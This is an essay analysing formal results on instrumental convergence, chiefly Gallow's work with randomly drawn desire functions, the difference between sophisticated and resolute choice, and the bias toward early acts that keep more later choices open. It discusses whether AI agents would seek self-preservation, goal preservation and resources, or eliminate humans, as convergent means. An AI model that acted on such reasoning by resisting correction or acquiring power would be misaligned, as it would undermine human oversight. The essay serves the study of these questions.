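# Sequential decisions and instrumental convergence: which early acts a random desire function favours

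## Desire functions, the convergence thesis and the one-off results

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final aims will tend to pursue them by the same means. According to the thesis, an agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to count grains of sand both have reason to stay in existence, gather materials and become more capable. Steve Omohundro wrote two early papers on the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave it the form that most later writers discuss. Much of the concern about highly capable AI systems relies on the thesis, because people can use it to predict what an agent will do without knowing what it wants.

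In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the convergence thesis formally by drawing an agent's desires at random and working out which acts those desires make rational. In a one-off decision, random desires don't favour any act over another, but in a sequence of decisions they favour some early acts. The sequential results build on the one-off results and use the same definitions.

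### Valuable to have, rational to pursue

Bostrom listed five convergent means. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists then, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. It will also do more for the goal if it still holds it, so it has a reason to resist changes to its final aims. Cognitive enhancement improves its decisions. Better technology lets it produce more of what it values from the same inputs. Once technology is mature, resources (matter, energy, space, time) can serve as raw material for almost any project.

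Bostrom qualified most of these. An agent might adopt a new final goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. New technology takes effort to learn and to integrate with existing technology. An agent that cannot extract resources easily may do better to leave them in the ground.

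These hedges mostly concern what an agent would have to give up to get such things, and Gallow uses the same concern to separate two claims in Bostrom's official statement. The first is that having these things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. The second, which Bostrom presents as an implication of the first, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The inference fails for people. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the time it would take is worth more to him than the money and the attempt might fail anyway. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the pursuit requires, the odds of success, the consequences of failure and what else the agent could be doing. Saying that an agent "will be incentivised" to do something makes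 it easy to mistake the first claim for the second.

The first claim is easy to establish. If "power" means an ability to serve one's ends without giving anything up, then power is valuable to every agent, but Gallow points out that the same is true of birthday candles that can be had without giving anything up. Only the second claim yields predictions about behaviour, so Gallow tests that one. David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) makes the same distinction, crediting Gallow, and adds an example. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

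Some people reply that these means would have such small drawbacks for a superintelligent agent that the gap closes. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small has already assumed something about its desires. That seems right about effort, delay and distraction. It is a weaker answer to the claim that a more capable agent would succeed more often when it tried, since the probability of success does not depend on the agent's desires.

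### Worlds, desire functions and expected utility

A *world* is a complete way things might turn out, for all the agent knows. Gallow assumes there are finitely many worlds. A *desire function* D assigns each world W a number, D(W), which is higher the better W satisfies the agent's desires. The set of all such functions is the space of all possible desires, including desires nobody has a word for.

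Each act A comes with a probability distribution P_A over worlds: how likely the agent takes each world to be, on the supposition that it does A. The *expected utility* of A is the average of the numbers, weighted by those probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W), summed over all worlds W.

A desire function *rationalises* an act when no available act has a higher expected utility by that function. Evidential decision theorists take P_A to be the agent's probabilities conditional on doing A, while causal decision theorists take it to measure what A would bring about. Gallow's results hold on either reading.

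The amount of detail included in a world matters. Suppose that for every world W the agent has an act that is certain to bring W about, and that it also has one uncertain act, B, which might lead to any of the worlds. The expected utility of B is an average of the worlds' values, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. So no desire function makes B better than every certain act. B can at most tie with the best of them, when the agent is indifferent among everything B might bring about.

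That conclusion depends on letting the same world follow from different acts. Gallow, adapting terms from the statistician Leonard Savage, calls a decision like this a *small-world* decision. In a *grand-world* decision, each world includes the act the agent chose, so no world can follow from two acts, and the agent may care about the act itself. An agent that enjoys suspense might then prefer B to every certain act. Gallow works mainly with grand-world decisions because he thinks real agents face them. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi could stop to put humanity's atoms to some other use, but it might prefer to keep calculating. A model that omits the interruption leaves out that possibility.

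### Why draw desires at random

Bostrom pairs the convergence thesis with the *orthogonality thesis*, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent agent could, for example, want nothing except more decimals of pi. If so, we cannot infer what an agent wants from its intelligence alone. Gallow concludes that anyone who created a superintelligent agent without designing its desires should regard them as a random draw from the whole space of possible desires. It would not help to check whether a handful of goals that come to mind favour hoarding resources, because those goals are human ones.

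A draw that builds in no preference for one kind of desire over another needs a definition. Gallow says that desires are *sampled randomly* when our probabilities about them meet three conditions:

1. Every world has the same expected value. Call it μ.
2. The probabilities are symmetric around μ: a world is as likely to be worth at least μ + x to the agent as it is to be worth at most μ − x.
3. The values of different worlds are independent, so that learning how much the agent likes some worlds gives no information about the others.

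A further smoothness condition on the distributions ensures that acts with different prospects have zero probability of tying exactly. For one result, Gallow makes the stronger assumption that desires are *sampled normally*, meaning that the values of all the worlds are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

Orthogonality does not by itself justify treating an agent's desires as a random draw. As Bostrom states it, the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible. He says that it does not make an agent's goals unpredictable, since we might know what its designers were aiming at, or that they had copied it from a human brain. Gallow concedes that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want any other particular thing, but sets the point aside for the sake of argument.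 Thorstad refuses to set it aside. He argues that we want to know what will happen given the choices human designers will make, and that we cannot learn this directly from a model without designers. Random sampling is best taken as a way to isolate what instrumental rationality contributes to behaviour when we know nothing about the desires it serves.

The third condition, independence, is also strong. It means that two worlds that differ only in the position of a single pebble can be the best and worst outcomes for the agent, even though they would be worth much the same by most desires anyone could name.

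On Gallow's modest definition, an act is convergent if an agent with a randomly drawn desire function has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from a menu of n acts.

### What desires can rationalise

Desires that give an agent no reason to pursue a given item on Bostrom's list are easy to find. An agent that wants only to die, and can do so at once, has no reason to preserve itself. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop advanced technology first. Gallow's Proposition 1 generalises from such cases to any two acts in a one-off decision whose probability distributions over worlds differ. Infinitely many desire functions make the first act more rational than the second, and infinitely many do the reverse.

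The proof builds the desires directly. If P_A and P_B differ, there is some set of worlds X that is more probable given A than given B. Assign one number, x, to every world in X and a smaller number, y, to every world outside it. The expected utility of A then exceeds that of B by

(x − y) × [P_A(X) − P_B(X)],

which is a product of two positive numbers. There are infinitely many pairs x and y to choose from, and exchanging the roles of A and B gives the other half of the claim.

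An act can beat one rival without beating all of them, as the uncertain act B showed. Proposition 2 is that in a grand-world decision, every act beats all its rivals under infinitely many desire functions. One such function assigns a number x to every world in which the agent does A, and a smaller number y to every other world. EU(A) is then x, and every alternative has expected utility y. An agent with these desires simply wants to do A. This may seem peculiar, but it is allowed if any desire is possible.

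Gallow calls these two results warm-up exercises. They do not affect the convergence thesis, because the thesis is about what is likely, and infinitely many exceptions can still be improbable.

### Why any two acts come out even

By Proposition 3, if desires are sampled randomly, then for any two acts A and B, the desires are exactly as likely to make A more rational than B as the reverse. This holds for any number of worlds with any probabilities, in both grand-world and small-world decisions.

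A small example shows why. Suppose A leads to world 1 for certain, B leads to world 2 or world 3 with equal probability, and μ is 5. Let the values drawn for worlds 1, 2 and 3 be 7, 4 and 6. Then EU(A) is 7, EU(B) is 5, and the agent prefers A. Reflecting each value around μ turns 7 into 3, 4 into 6 and 6 into 4. EU(A) is now 3, EU(B) is still 5, and the agent prefers B.

Every desire function has a mirror image of this kind, with 2μ − D(W) in place of D(W). Because the probabilities in P_A add up to one, the reflection turns EU(A) into 2μ − EU(A). It does the same to EU(B), so the order of the two expected utilities is reversed. Symmetry and independence together make each desire function as likely as its reflection, so a random desire function is as likely to favour A as B. Gallow's own proof uses characteristic functions, a standard tool for sums of independent random quantities, but it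 relies on the same symmetry.

The argument requires less than Gallow assumes, only that a whole desire function and its reflection be equally likely. That can be true even when similar worlds have similar values, so the result holds without independence, which some may find unrealistic. The tie would break if there were some reason to expect the agent to like one sort of world better than another, and designers and training might well supply one.

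Let A be seizing a continent's mineral wealth and B be sitting still for an afternoon. A random desire function is equally likely to favour either. Many readers will find that absurd, and may well suspect that the description of A leaves something out. The same symmetry also limits how likely any act is to be best. To be the best of several acts, A has to beat B in particular, which it does only half the time. So in a one-off decision, random desires can make one act more likely than its rivals to be uniquely best, but its chance is never better than even, however many alternatives there are.

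### Three or more acts: the advantage of leaving less to chance

Even odds within every pair do not add up to even odds overall. Suppose that the agent's desires are sampled normally. The expected utility of A is a weighted average of independent draws, each with standard deviation σ, so it has a bell curve of its own. The centre is μ for every act. The width is σ multiplied by what Gallow calls the *magnitude* of P_A:

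‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²).

An act's magnitude is the distance from the origin to the point whose coordinates are the probabilities the act gives to each world. An act with a single certain outcome has magnitude 1. An act with N equally likely outcomes has magnitude 1/√N, which is about 0.71 for two outcomes and 0.5 for four. The magnitude is smaller the more widely an act spreads its probability, because good and bad worlds tend to offset each other in a broad average. In Gallow's phrase, an act with a larger magnitude *leaves less to chance*.

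According to Proposition 4, in a grand-world decision with normally sampled desires, the probability that A is the best act rises with the magnitude of P_A. Gallow illustrates this with three bell curves that have the same centre but different widths, and reports that the corresponding acts are best about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of the time. Standard deviations in the ratio 4:3:2 reproduce those figures, and so would the following three acts.

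| Act | What the agent expects from it | Magnitude | Chance of being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | one certain world | 1 | 38% |
| B | two worlds, at about 68% and 32% | 0.75 | 33% |
| A | four equally likely worlds | 0.5 | 29% |

For three acts, one can check the numbers by hand. The chance that an act is best is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), where ρ is the correlation between its leads over the other two. For C, ρ is 16/√(20 × 25), or about 0.72, so its chance is 38 per cent.

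C's expected utility is more likely than A's to be extreme, in either direction. By symmetry, C is the act most likely to be worst as well as the act most likely to be best, with a probability of 38 per cent in each case, so it does not have better prospects than A in any ordinary sense. But the agent takes only the top act and rejects the others, whether they rank second or last. An act is therefore more likely to be chosen if its expected utility varies more.

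Gallow's printed proof needs a small repair. Gallow writes the chance that A is best as an integral over how well A does, and infers that a larger magnitude raises every factor inside the integral. This is true only where A does better than average; where A does worse, a larger magnitude makes it do worse still, and the factors shrink. The proposition still holds because the losses are smaller than the gains, since an act that does badly already had little chance of beating all its other rivals. With only one rival, the gains and losses cancel exactly and the chance stays at one half, as Proposition 3 requires.

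One-off decisions are therefore subject to a real bias, though apparently not one that the convergence thesis predicted. Gallow sees no general link between leaving less to chance and the items on Bostrom's list. Cognitive enhancement, if anything, leaves more to chance, since the agent cannot tell beforehand what its improved self will choose. If the agent is a novel and disruptive presence, its survival may make the future harder to predict than its death would. Gallow also doubts that the bias favours getting rid of humans, or even that a world without them would be more predictable. And the magnitude of an act reflects the agent's uncertainty about everything that follows from it, including how people would respond to an attempt to exterminate them, which could be very hard to predict.

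The size of the effect also matters, since an option can be favoured over others and still be unlikely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but they will probably not say 500,000,000.

### A floor under every act

The last of the one-off results, Proposition 5, gives a minimum probability for each act. If desires are sampled randomly, an agent facing a grand-world decision with n acts has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of choosing any given act. This minimum is 25 per cent for three acts, 12.5 per cent for four and about 0.2 per cent for ten.

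The proof compares A with its n − 1 rivals one at a time. By Proposition 3, A beats the first with probability one half. Beating one rival is, if anything, evidence that A's expected utility is high, so A's chance of beating each further rival is at least one half. Multiplying these probabilities gives the bound. The evidence step requires the acts' expected utilities to be independent, which grand worlds guarantee. The bound fails in the small-world case described earlier, where the uncertain act has no chance of coming out ahead.

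An act's probability of being best is close to the floor when the act leaves far more to chance than any of its rivals. Its expected utility then stays close to μ, so it is best only if every rival's expected utility falls below μ, which happens half the time for each rival. For any three acts, the floor and the ceiling put each act's probability of being best between 25 and 50 per cent.

### What a one-off decision leaves out

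Seizing the mineral wealth seemed more likely than not to be better than sitting still because the agent could use the minerals afterwards. In a one-off decision, there are worlds with probabilities and values attached, but the agent makes no later choice. Jeremy Gillen raised this complaint with Gallow in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, a collection of the philosopher's online exchanges. He objected that none of the models even contains an act analogous to the means on Bostrom's list. Gallow replied that the aim had been to prove things about every model, not about a particular one.

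Both are right, and the omission is the agent's later choices. Suppose an act leads to a room with two prizes. If chance decides which prize the agent gets, the act is worth the average of the two, and by Proposition 3 it is equally likely to be better or worse than an act that leads to a single certain prize. If the agent will be free to pick, the act can be worth the better of the two prizes, which gives it an advantage because the larger of two random values tends to exceed a single random value. How this advantage affects the decision to enter the room depends on whether the agent fixes a complete plan at the start or predicts what it will want to do once inside.

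## How an agent chooses when decisions come in stages

Fixing a complete plan and predicting one's later choices usually lead to the same first act. When they don't, philosophers disagree about which method is rational.

### Working backwards through a tree

A *decision tree* shows the order in which things can happen. At a *choice node*, usually drawn as a square, the agent picks a branch. At a *chance node*, usually drawn as a circle, the branch depends on something outside the agent's control, and each branch has a probability. Every path ends in an outcome, and the agent's desire function assigns each outcome a value.

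Suppose an agent can take a prize worth 6 now or walk down a corridor. A fair coin determines whether the corridor leads to a red room, with prizes worth 9 and 2, or a blue room, with prizes worth 5 and 4. The agent may take one prize from the room it reaches. *Backward induction* starts with the last choices. In the red room the agent would take the 9, and in the blue room the 5, so the rooms are worth 9 and 5. The corridor is therefore worth ½ × 9 + ½ × 5 = 7. That is more than 6, so the agent takes the corridor. If a second coin picked the prize in each room, the corridor would be worth only 5, and the agent would do better to take the 6.

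The agent could also compare plans. A plan has to say what the agent would do in each room, even though it will see only one of them, so four plans begin with the corridor.

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Take the sure prize | 6 |
| Corridor; 9 if red, 5 if blue | 7 |
| Corridor; 9 if red, 4 if blue | 6.5 |
| Corridor; 2 if red, 5 if blue | 3.5 |
| Corridor; 2 if red, 4 if blue | 3 |

The best plan takes the corridor, and in each room it tells the agent to do what it would want to do there anyway.

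### Ulysses and his later self

Ulysses, in Homer's *Odyssey*, can't count on that agreement. He has to sail past an island where the Sirens sing, and he would most like to hear them and then sail home. But he predicts that once he hears the song, he will want to stay on the island for good. He can instead have his crew tie him to the mast, which gets him home but humiliates him somewhat.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry uses the story of Ulysses to distinguish kinds of chooser. A *naive* chooser assumes it can follow any path through the decision tree. A naive Ulysses sails unrestrained, meaning to go home, and stays on the island. A *sophisticated* chooser uses backward induction: it predicts its later choices and takes them as given when deciding what to do now. A sophisticated Ulysses sees that he won't sail home if he is free to stay, so he orders his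 crew to tie him up.

Gianna Lotito, an economist, traces the problem of inconsistent choice over time to a 1956 article by Robert Strotz about people who discount the future. If the value of a reward falls by the same proportion with each day of delay, a person's ranking of two dated rewards stays the same as the dates approach. With any other pattern of discounting, the ranking can reverse. Someone may prefer saving to spending when the choice is a year away, then prefer spending when the day comes. Strotz's remedy, called consistent planning, was to choose the best of the plans one will actually follow. Alfred Marshall had already noticed that poor people preferred buying small amounts of coal or alcohol at retail to keeping a cheaper stock at home. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Strotz was the first theorist to explain the need for such commitments by inconsistent discounting.

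A *resolute* chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if a later act in it no longer has the highest expected utility when the time comes. Edward McClennen defended this theory in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). On a literal reading, Ulysses would sail unrestrained and hold his course. The encyclopedia entry gives a narrower reading. Ulysses's attitudes change along the way, and on this reading resolute choice departs from sophisticated choice only in cases unlike his.

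Some agents can also bind themselves, as Ulysses does with ropes. Gallow considers an agent that can do this from within, by forming an intention to follow a plan and removing its own later ability to revise that intention. This agent behaves exactly like a resolute one, although the resolute agent sticks to the plan while still able to abandon it.

### Paying to stay ignorant

Gallow separates the sophisticated and resolute theories with a case he calls Pay for Ignorance. An agent wants only paperclips and values each one equally. At stage 1 it can hand over 90 paperclips or none, and at stage 2 it can hand over 1 or none. Yesterday a predictor that is never wrong studied the agent's program and predicted its choice at stage 2. If the predictor expected the agent to hand over the single paperclip, the agent received 100 paperclips in advance. The agent learns what the prediction was only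 if it keeps its 90 paperclips at stage 1. It knows all of this.

| What the agent does | Total if the predictor expected it to pay 1 | Total if the predictor expected it to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 90, then pay 1 | 99 | −1 |
| Keep the 90, then refuse | 100 | 0 |
| Hand over the 90, then pay 1 | 9 | −91 |
| Hand over the 90, then refuse | 10 | −90 |

Suppose the agent is an evidential decision theorist, which means it chooses the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If it knows the prediction, refusing to pay at stage 2 leaves it one paperclip better off, whatever the prediction was. If it doesn't know, it faces a version of *Newcomb's problem*, in which a reliable predictor has already granted or withheld a reward based on how it expected the agent to choose. Paying would then be good news, because it would indicate that the 100 paperclips had already arrived.

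A sophisticated agent works backwards from these two facts. If it keeps its 90 paperclips, it will learn the prediction and then refuse to pay the 1. An accurate predictor will have foreseen the refusal, so the agent expects to gain nothing. If it hands over the 90, it will stay ignorant and pay the 1, for an expected net gain of 100 − 91 = 9. It therefore pays 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction.

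A resolute agent compares whole plans instead. The best plan is to keep the 90 and give up the 1, which should leave it with 99. The agent follows this plan even after learning that the 100 paperclips are already there. But if it began at stage 2, already knowing the prediction, it would refuse to give up the 1, because it would have no earlier plan to keep.

The theories also disagree about what an agent did wrong if it paid at neither stage. It should have paid the 90 according to the sophisticated theory, and the 1 according to the resolute theory.

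Gallow remarks that the choice of evidential decision theory makes no difference. That is true of the general distinction between sophisticated and resolute agents, but in this tree the two choose alike if they follow causal decision theory. The prediction is already fixed, so both would refuse at both stages. They would choose differently only if the predictor examined the agent after it had settled on a plan.

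Gillen also objected to this example when discussing *Instrumental Convergence?*, the draft Gallow posted in 2023, because he thought a Newcomb problem distracted from instrumental convergence. Gallow replied that he had used it only to explain the distinction between resolute and sophisticated agents, and did not assume that a superintelligent agent would face such a problem. The distinction matters to him because a resolute agent turns a sequence of decisions into a single choice among plans, while a sophisticated agent makes a series of separate choices.

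### When the two methods agree

In the corridor example, backward induction and the comparison of plans gave the same answer. They will do so in any finite tree that meets four conditions:

1. The agent's desires stay the same throughout.
2. The agent updates its beliefs by *conditioning*: when it learns something, its new probabilities are its old ones conditional on what it has learned.
3. The agent's desires concern outcomes, and it ranks its prospects by the expected value of those outcomes. It gives no extra weight to which plan it was following or to what might have happened on other branches.
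4. Nobody's prediction of its choices affects the payoffs or the chance of reaching any part of the tree.

To see why, take a plan that begins with some first act and then meets a chance node leading to several choice nodes. Its expected utility is

EU(plan) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ,

where pᵢ is the probability of reaching choice node i, and uᵢ is the expected utility, from there on, of what the plan prescribes. If the probabilities don't depend on what the plan prescribes, the sum is largest when every uᵢ is as large as it can be. So the best plan prescribes the best available continuation at each node. With fixed desires, conditioning and a concern only for outcomes, the agent will calculate the same uᵢ when it arrives, and will therefore choose that continuation without any need for resolve. Repeating the argument from the last stage to the first covers a tree of any finite length. Exact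 ties can leave more than one best first act, but Gallow's smoothness condition makes ties between different prospects vanishingly unlikely.

*Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) studies the same relation for arbitrary choice rules, including those that don't maximise expected utility. Where its backward induction theorem applies, the part of an optimal plan that falls within any later portion of the tree is also optimal for that portion.

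In Ulysses's case, the agent's desires change. The song gives him a new ranking of home and island, so the uᵢ he calculates near the island differs from the one he calculated when he set out.

An agent that will overreact to evidence does not update by conditioning. Suppose it now thinks that a certain signal would make rain 80 per cent likely, but knows that on seeing the signal it will become 95 per cent confident. Someone will then offer it a bet that pays 1 if it rains and costs 9 if it doesn't. By the agent's present estimate, the bet would be worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 after the signal, so the best plan is to decline. But once it has seen the signal, the agent will value the bet at 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 and accept. A sophisticated agent would pay up to 1, by its present estimate, to make such a bet unavailable once it had seen the signal. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proved, as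 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that any sophisticated agent that plans to learn in some way other than conditioning will, in some specially contrived tree, choose a strategy that is certain to leave it worse off than another it could have followed.

In Pay for Ignorance, the agent's desires are constant and it can update without trouble, but the prediction makes the probabilities depend on the agent's plan. At the node where the agent learns that the predictor expected it to pay, refusing gives it 100 paperclips instead of 99. But an agent that would refuse there has almost no chance of reaching that node. Raising uᵢ lowers pᵢ, so the agent can't find the best plan by improving each part separately.

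Backward induction also needs a last choice to start from. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) imagine Satan offering Eve an apple in infinitely many slices, one after another. She would be better off taking any given slice, whatever she does with the others, but if she takes infinitely many she loses her place in Eden. If Eve can bind herself in advance, she can settle on a large finite number of slices. Otherwise, she may choose sensibly at every step and still lose her place in Eden.

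When the conditions hold, a sophisticated agent and a resolute agent with the same desire function choose the same first act, ties aside. So if the desire function is drawn at random, any given first act is as likely to be chosen by one as by the other. If the two probabilities differ, as Gallow suggests they do in a repeated game of Russian roulette, either some condition has failed or the calculation relies on a further assumption about how likely each plan is.

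### Whether it is rational to keep to the plan

The resolute agent finishes Pay for Ignorance with 90 more paperclips than the sophisticated one, and paperclips are all that either of them wants. Gauthier and McClennen take results like this as evidence about what rationality is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) entry presents their view through Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You get the money before it is time to drink, so by then you have nothing to gain from drinking. If you foresee this, you will struggle to form the intention at all. Gauthier and McClennen hold that a rational person should act on whichever way of deliberating serves her concerns best, even when a particular act it requires doesn't serve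 them. She can therefore form the intention, collect the money and drink. As in Pay for Ignorance, the theories give different answers because the payoff depends on the agent's plan as well as on what it does.

Many people find it absurd to drink the toxin once the money is in the bank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory raises the related objection that it is hard to see what it would mean for an agent to choose against its preferences in order to honour an old plan. If the agent cares about keeping commitments, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and then the agent isn't choosing against its preferences. The entry also suggests that defenders of resolute choice may have in mind a different kind of tree, in which the agent isn't really free to choose at the later "choice points". The objection is strong if an agent's preferences are simply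 whatever guides its free choices, but weaker if the preferences that matter are preferences among outcomes, since an agent could keep those and still follow a plan.

Johanna Thoma discusses that distinction in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018). Her example is the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries with 100 tickets.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
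|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| Lottery B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Lottery C | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| Lottery D | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer B to A and C to D. If money is all that matters in the outcomes, no expected utility maximiser can have both preferences. Expected utility theory requires preferences to be *separable*, meaning that what an agent prefers on some tickets doesn't depend on what the other tickets pay. A and B pay the same as each other on the first 89 tickets, and so do C and D. On the other 11 tickets, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D.

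Thoma gives these preferences to an agent called Frieda and has her choose between C and D in stages. Frieda first learns whether the winning ticket is among the last 11. If it is, she chooses between a certain million and a ten-in-eleven chance of five million. She then prefers the certain million, which amounts to D, although she preferred C at the start. Her desires haven't changed and nobody has predicted her choice, but she violates the requirement to rank prospects by the expected value of their outcomes. If someone offers beforehand to bind her to C for a small fee, a sophisticated Frieda accepts. Whichever ticket wins, she ends up poorer by the fee than if she had declined and then taken the gamble.

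The economist Peter Hammond (1988) used such examples to defend expected utility theory. He required an agent to choose by backward induction and also to end up with the course of action it would have picked at the outset. Under some technical assumptions, only an expected utility maximiser can do both. Thoma replies that the two requirements depend on different views of what the agent's ends are. If Frieda's ends are given by her preferences among the prospects still open to her, she should use backward induction, and it doesn't matter that she abandons her original plan. If they are given by her preferences among the prospects she had at the start, she should keep to that plan rather than use backward induction.

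If instead only outcomes count, Frieda's fee is a waste and she can be criticised for paying it. But her preference for the certain million is then only a means to her ends, and Thoma argues that rationality leaves agents some latitude about such means. If the Cookie Monster wants only cookies, it may rationally accept or refuse to swap 40 of them for an even chance of 100. Frieda may likewise take the gamble against her preference and save the fee, as a resolute chooser would. Teddy Seidenfeld, a critic of Hammond's argument, objects that this option isn't available to Frieda, since she won't in fact take the gamble. Thoma answers that it is unavailable only because Frieda is sophisticated, and whether she has to be is what they disagree about. This reply seems right, but it shows only that resolute choice can be permissible. Thoma doesn't settle which view of an agent's ends is correct.

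Gallow assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so it never has Frieda's problem. But if Thoma is right that instrumental rationality permits preferences like Frieda's, a randomly drawn desire function doesn't fully determine what a rational agent will do, because the agent's attitude to risk is still unknown. One could include in the description of each world the risks the agent took, and Gallow's grand worlds can hold that much detail. Thoma warns that this creates so many outcomes that it is difficult to give choice under uncertainty any structure.

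Gallow doesn't choose between the two theories and considers both kinds of agent. For a resolute agent, or one that can bind itself, his results for one-off decisions apply directly, with plans in place of acts, so randomly sampled desires are equally likely to favour either of two plans. But several plans can share a first act, as four of the five did in the corridor example.

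## Early acts that open more later choices

An agent takes a first act whenever its best plan begins with that act. An act that begins many plans therefore has more chances to begin the best one than an act that begins only one plan. As a result, randomly sampled desires tend to favour first acts that leave more choices for later, a tendency called the *more-choices bias*.

### Take or Wait

Gallow introduces the bias with a game called Take or Wait. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. The agent knows all the prizes from the start. To keep the game finite, suppose an agent that turns down every other prize gets the last one. Each world specifies only the agent's choices and the prize it ends up with.

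If three prizes are worth 5, 3 and 8 to the agent, it waits twice and takes the third. It takes the first prize only if that prize is the best. If the values of n prizes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each prize is equally likely to be the best, so the agent takes the first with probability 1/n and waits on the first day with probability 1 − 1/n.

| Number of prizes | Chance of taking the first | Chance of waiting | Average value of the best later prize, with normally sampled desires |
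|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | μ |
| 3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | μ + 0.56σ |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | μ + 1.49σ |

With two prizes there is no bias, because an agent that waits has only one left to take. If there are ten, waiting lets the agent choose among nine, and the best of nine random values is usually well above average.

The agent doesn't generally prefer later prizes to earlier ones. With ten prizes, it is as likely to end up with the first as with the ninth. The bias towards waiting also fades as the prizes run out. On the ninth day only two prizes are left, so an agent that is still playing is as likely to take one as to wait for the other. The same reasoning applies when both first acts leave a choice. If one act leads to a choice among three prizes and the other among seven, the agent takes the second act 70 per cent of the time.

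The 1/n figure depends on the prizes' values having the same distribution, which Gallow's definition of random sampling does not require. If the spreads differ, the first prize's chance of being the best can lie anywhere between the floor and the ceiling for one-off acts. It is near 1/2 when the first prize's value varies far more than the others, and near 1/2^(n−1) when it varies far less. With ten prizes, the chance of waiting can be anywhere from about 50 to 99.8 per cent. Gallow writes that the first prize's chance is "far less than 50%" when desires are sampled randomly. For that to follow, the values also need broadly similar spreads, as they have when desires are sampled normally.

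### Many plans, or one value against the best of many

Gallow explains the bias differently for each of two kinds of chooser. A resolute chooser compares whole plans. Take or Wait has n plans, one for each prize, and each leads with certainty to a single world. Since no plan leaves more to chance than another, all n are equally likely to be best when desires are normally sampled. One plan takes the first prize, and the other n − 1 begin by waiting.

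A sophisticated chooser predicts that if it waits, it will take the best of the remaining prizes, so it compares the first prize with the best of the others. The first prize has an even chance of being worth more than any particular one of the others, but the chooser takes it only if it is worth more than all of them.

Gallow cautions that the size of the bias may differ between the two kinds of chooser. In Take or Wait it is the same, because both explanations give the probability that the first prize isn't the best. The explanation that compares the first prize with the best later value works in any tree where the agent can predict its choices, provided chance events are weighted properly. The one that counts plans works only if the plans are equally likely to be best.

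In the corridor example, counting plans underestimates the sure prize's chance of being best. Only one of the five plans took that prize, which suggests a 20 per cent chance, but the actual chance is about 31 per cent if the five prizes have independent, normally distributed values. The agent can choose a prize only after reaching a room it didn't choose, so the corridor is worth the average of the best prize in each room, which is usually less than the best of all four prizes.

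### Comparing plans and comparing first acts

In Take or Wait, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, as Proposition 3 requires, but it is more likely to wait than to take the first prize. With three prizes, a, b and c, there are six equally likely rankings.

| Ranking, best first | Best plan | First act |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | take a | take |
| a, c, b | take a | take |
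| b, a, c | wait, then take b | wait |
| b, c, a | wait, then take b | wait |
| c, a, b | wait twice and get c | wait |
| c, b, a | wait twice and get c | wait |

Prize a ranks above b in three of the six rankings and above c in three. So the plan to take a is equally likely to be better or worse than either of the other plans. But the agent takes a at the start in only two of the six rankings, because in the other four its best plan is to wait and then take b or c.

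This limits what we can infer from Proposition 3 about early acts. In the discussion of his 2023 draft, Gallow told one commenter that, given a plan for self-preservation and any other plan, a random desire function is equally likely to favour either over the other. That is true of any two plans, but it leaves open how likely the agent is to protect itself at the first stage. If most of the available plans begin with self-protection, it can be the likely first act even though no single plan is likely.

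Gillen objected to the use of Proposition 3 for this reason, and suggested a different test for sequential decisions. An initial act would count as convergent if the agent has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n initial acts. This seems the better definition for predicting what an agent will do first, because an observer sees the agent wait but may never learn which plan it had in mind. Waiting passes this test in Take or Wait whenever there are at least three prizes. Gallow had already concluded that waiting is convergent, so the disagreement was mainly over whether even odds between plans count against the convergence thesis, which they don't when the thesis is about early acts.

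### When a larger set of choices is an advantage

The bias doesn't depend on prizes with independent values. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares acts by their *available sets*. An act's available set contains every lottery (probability distribution over final outcomes) that the agent can still bring about after the act.

Tarsney also uses random desires, but under different conditions. Swapping the values of any two outcomes must not change the desire function's probability, no desire function may be ruled out beforehand, and the agent must not be indifferent among all outcomes. The values needn't be independent.

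Suppose one act's available set contains every lottery in another's, plus at least one more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely than not to take the act with the larger set. The larger set is never worse, and for some desires one of the extra lotteries is strictly better than anything in the smaller set. When the two sets tie, the agent picks between the acts at random.

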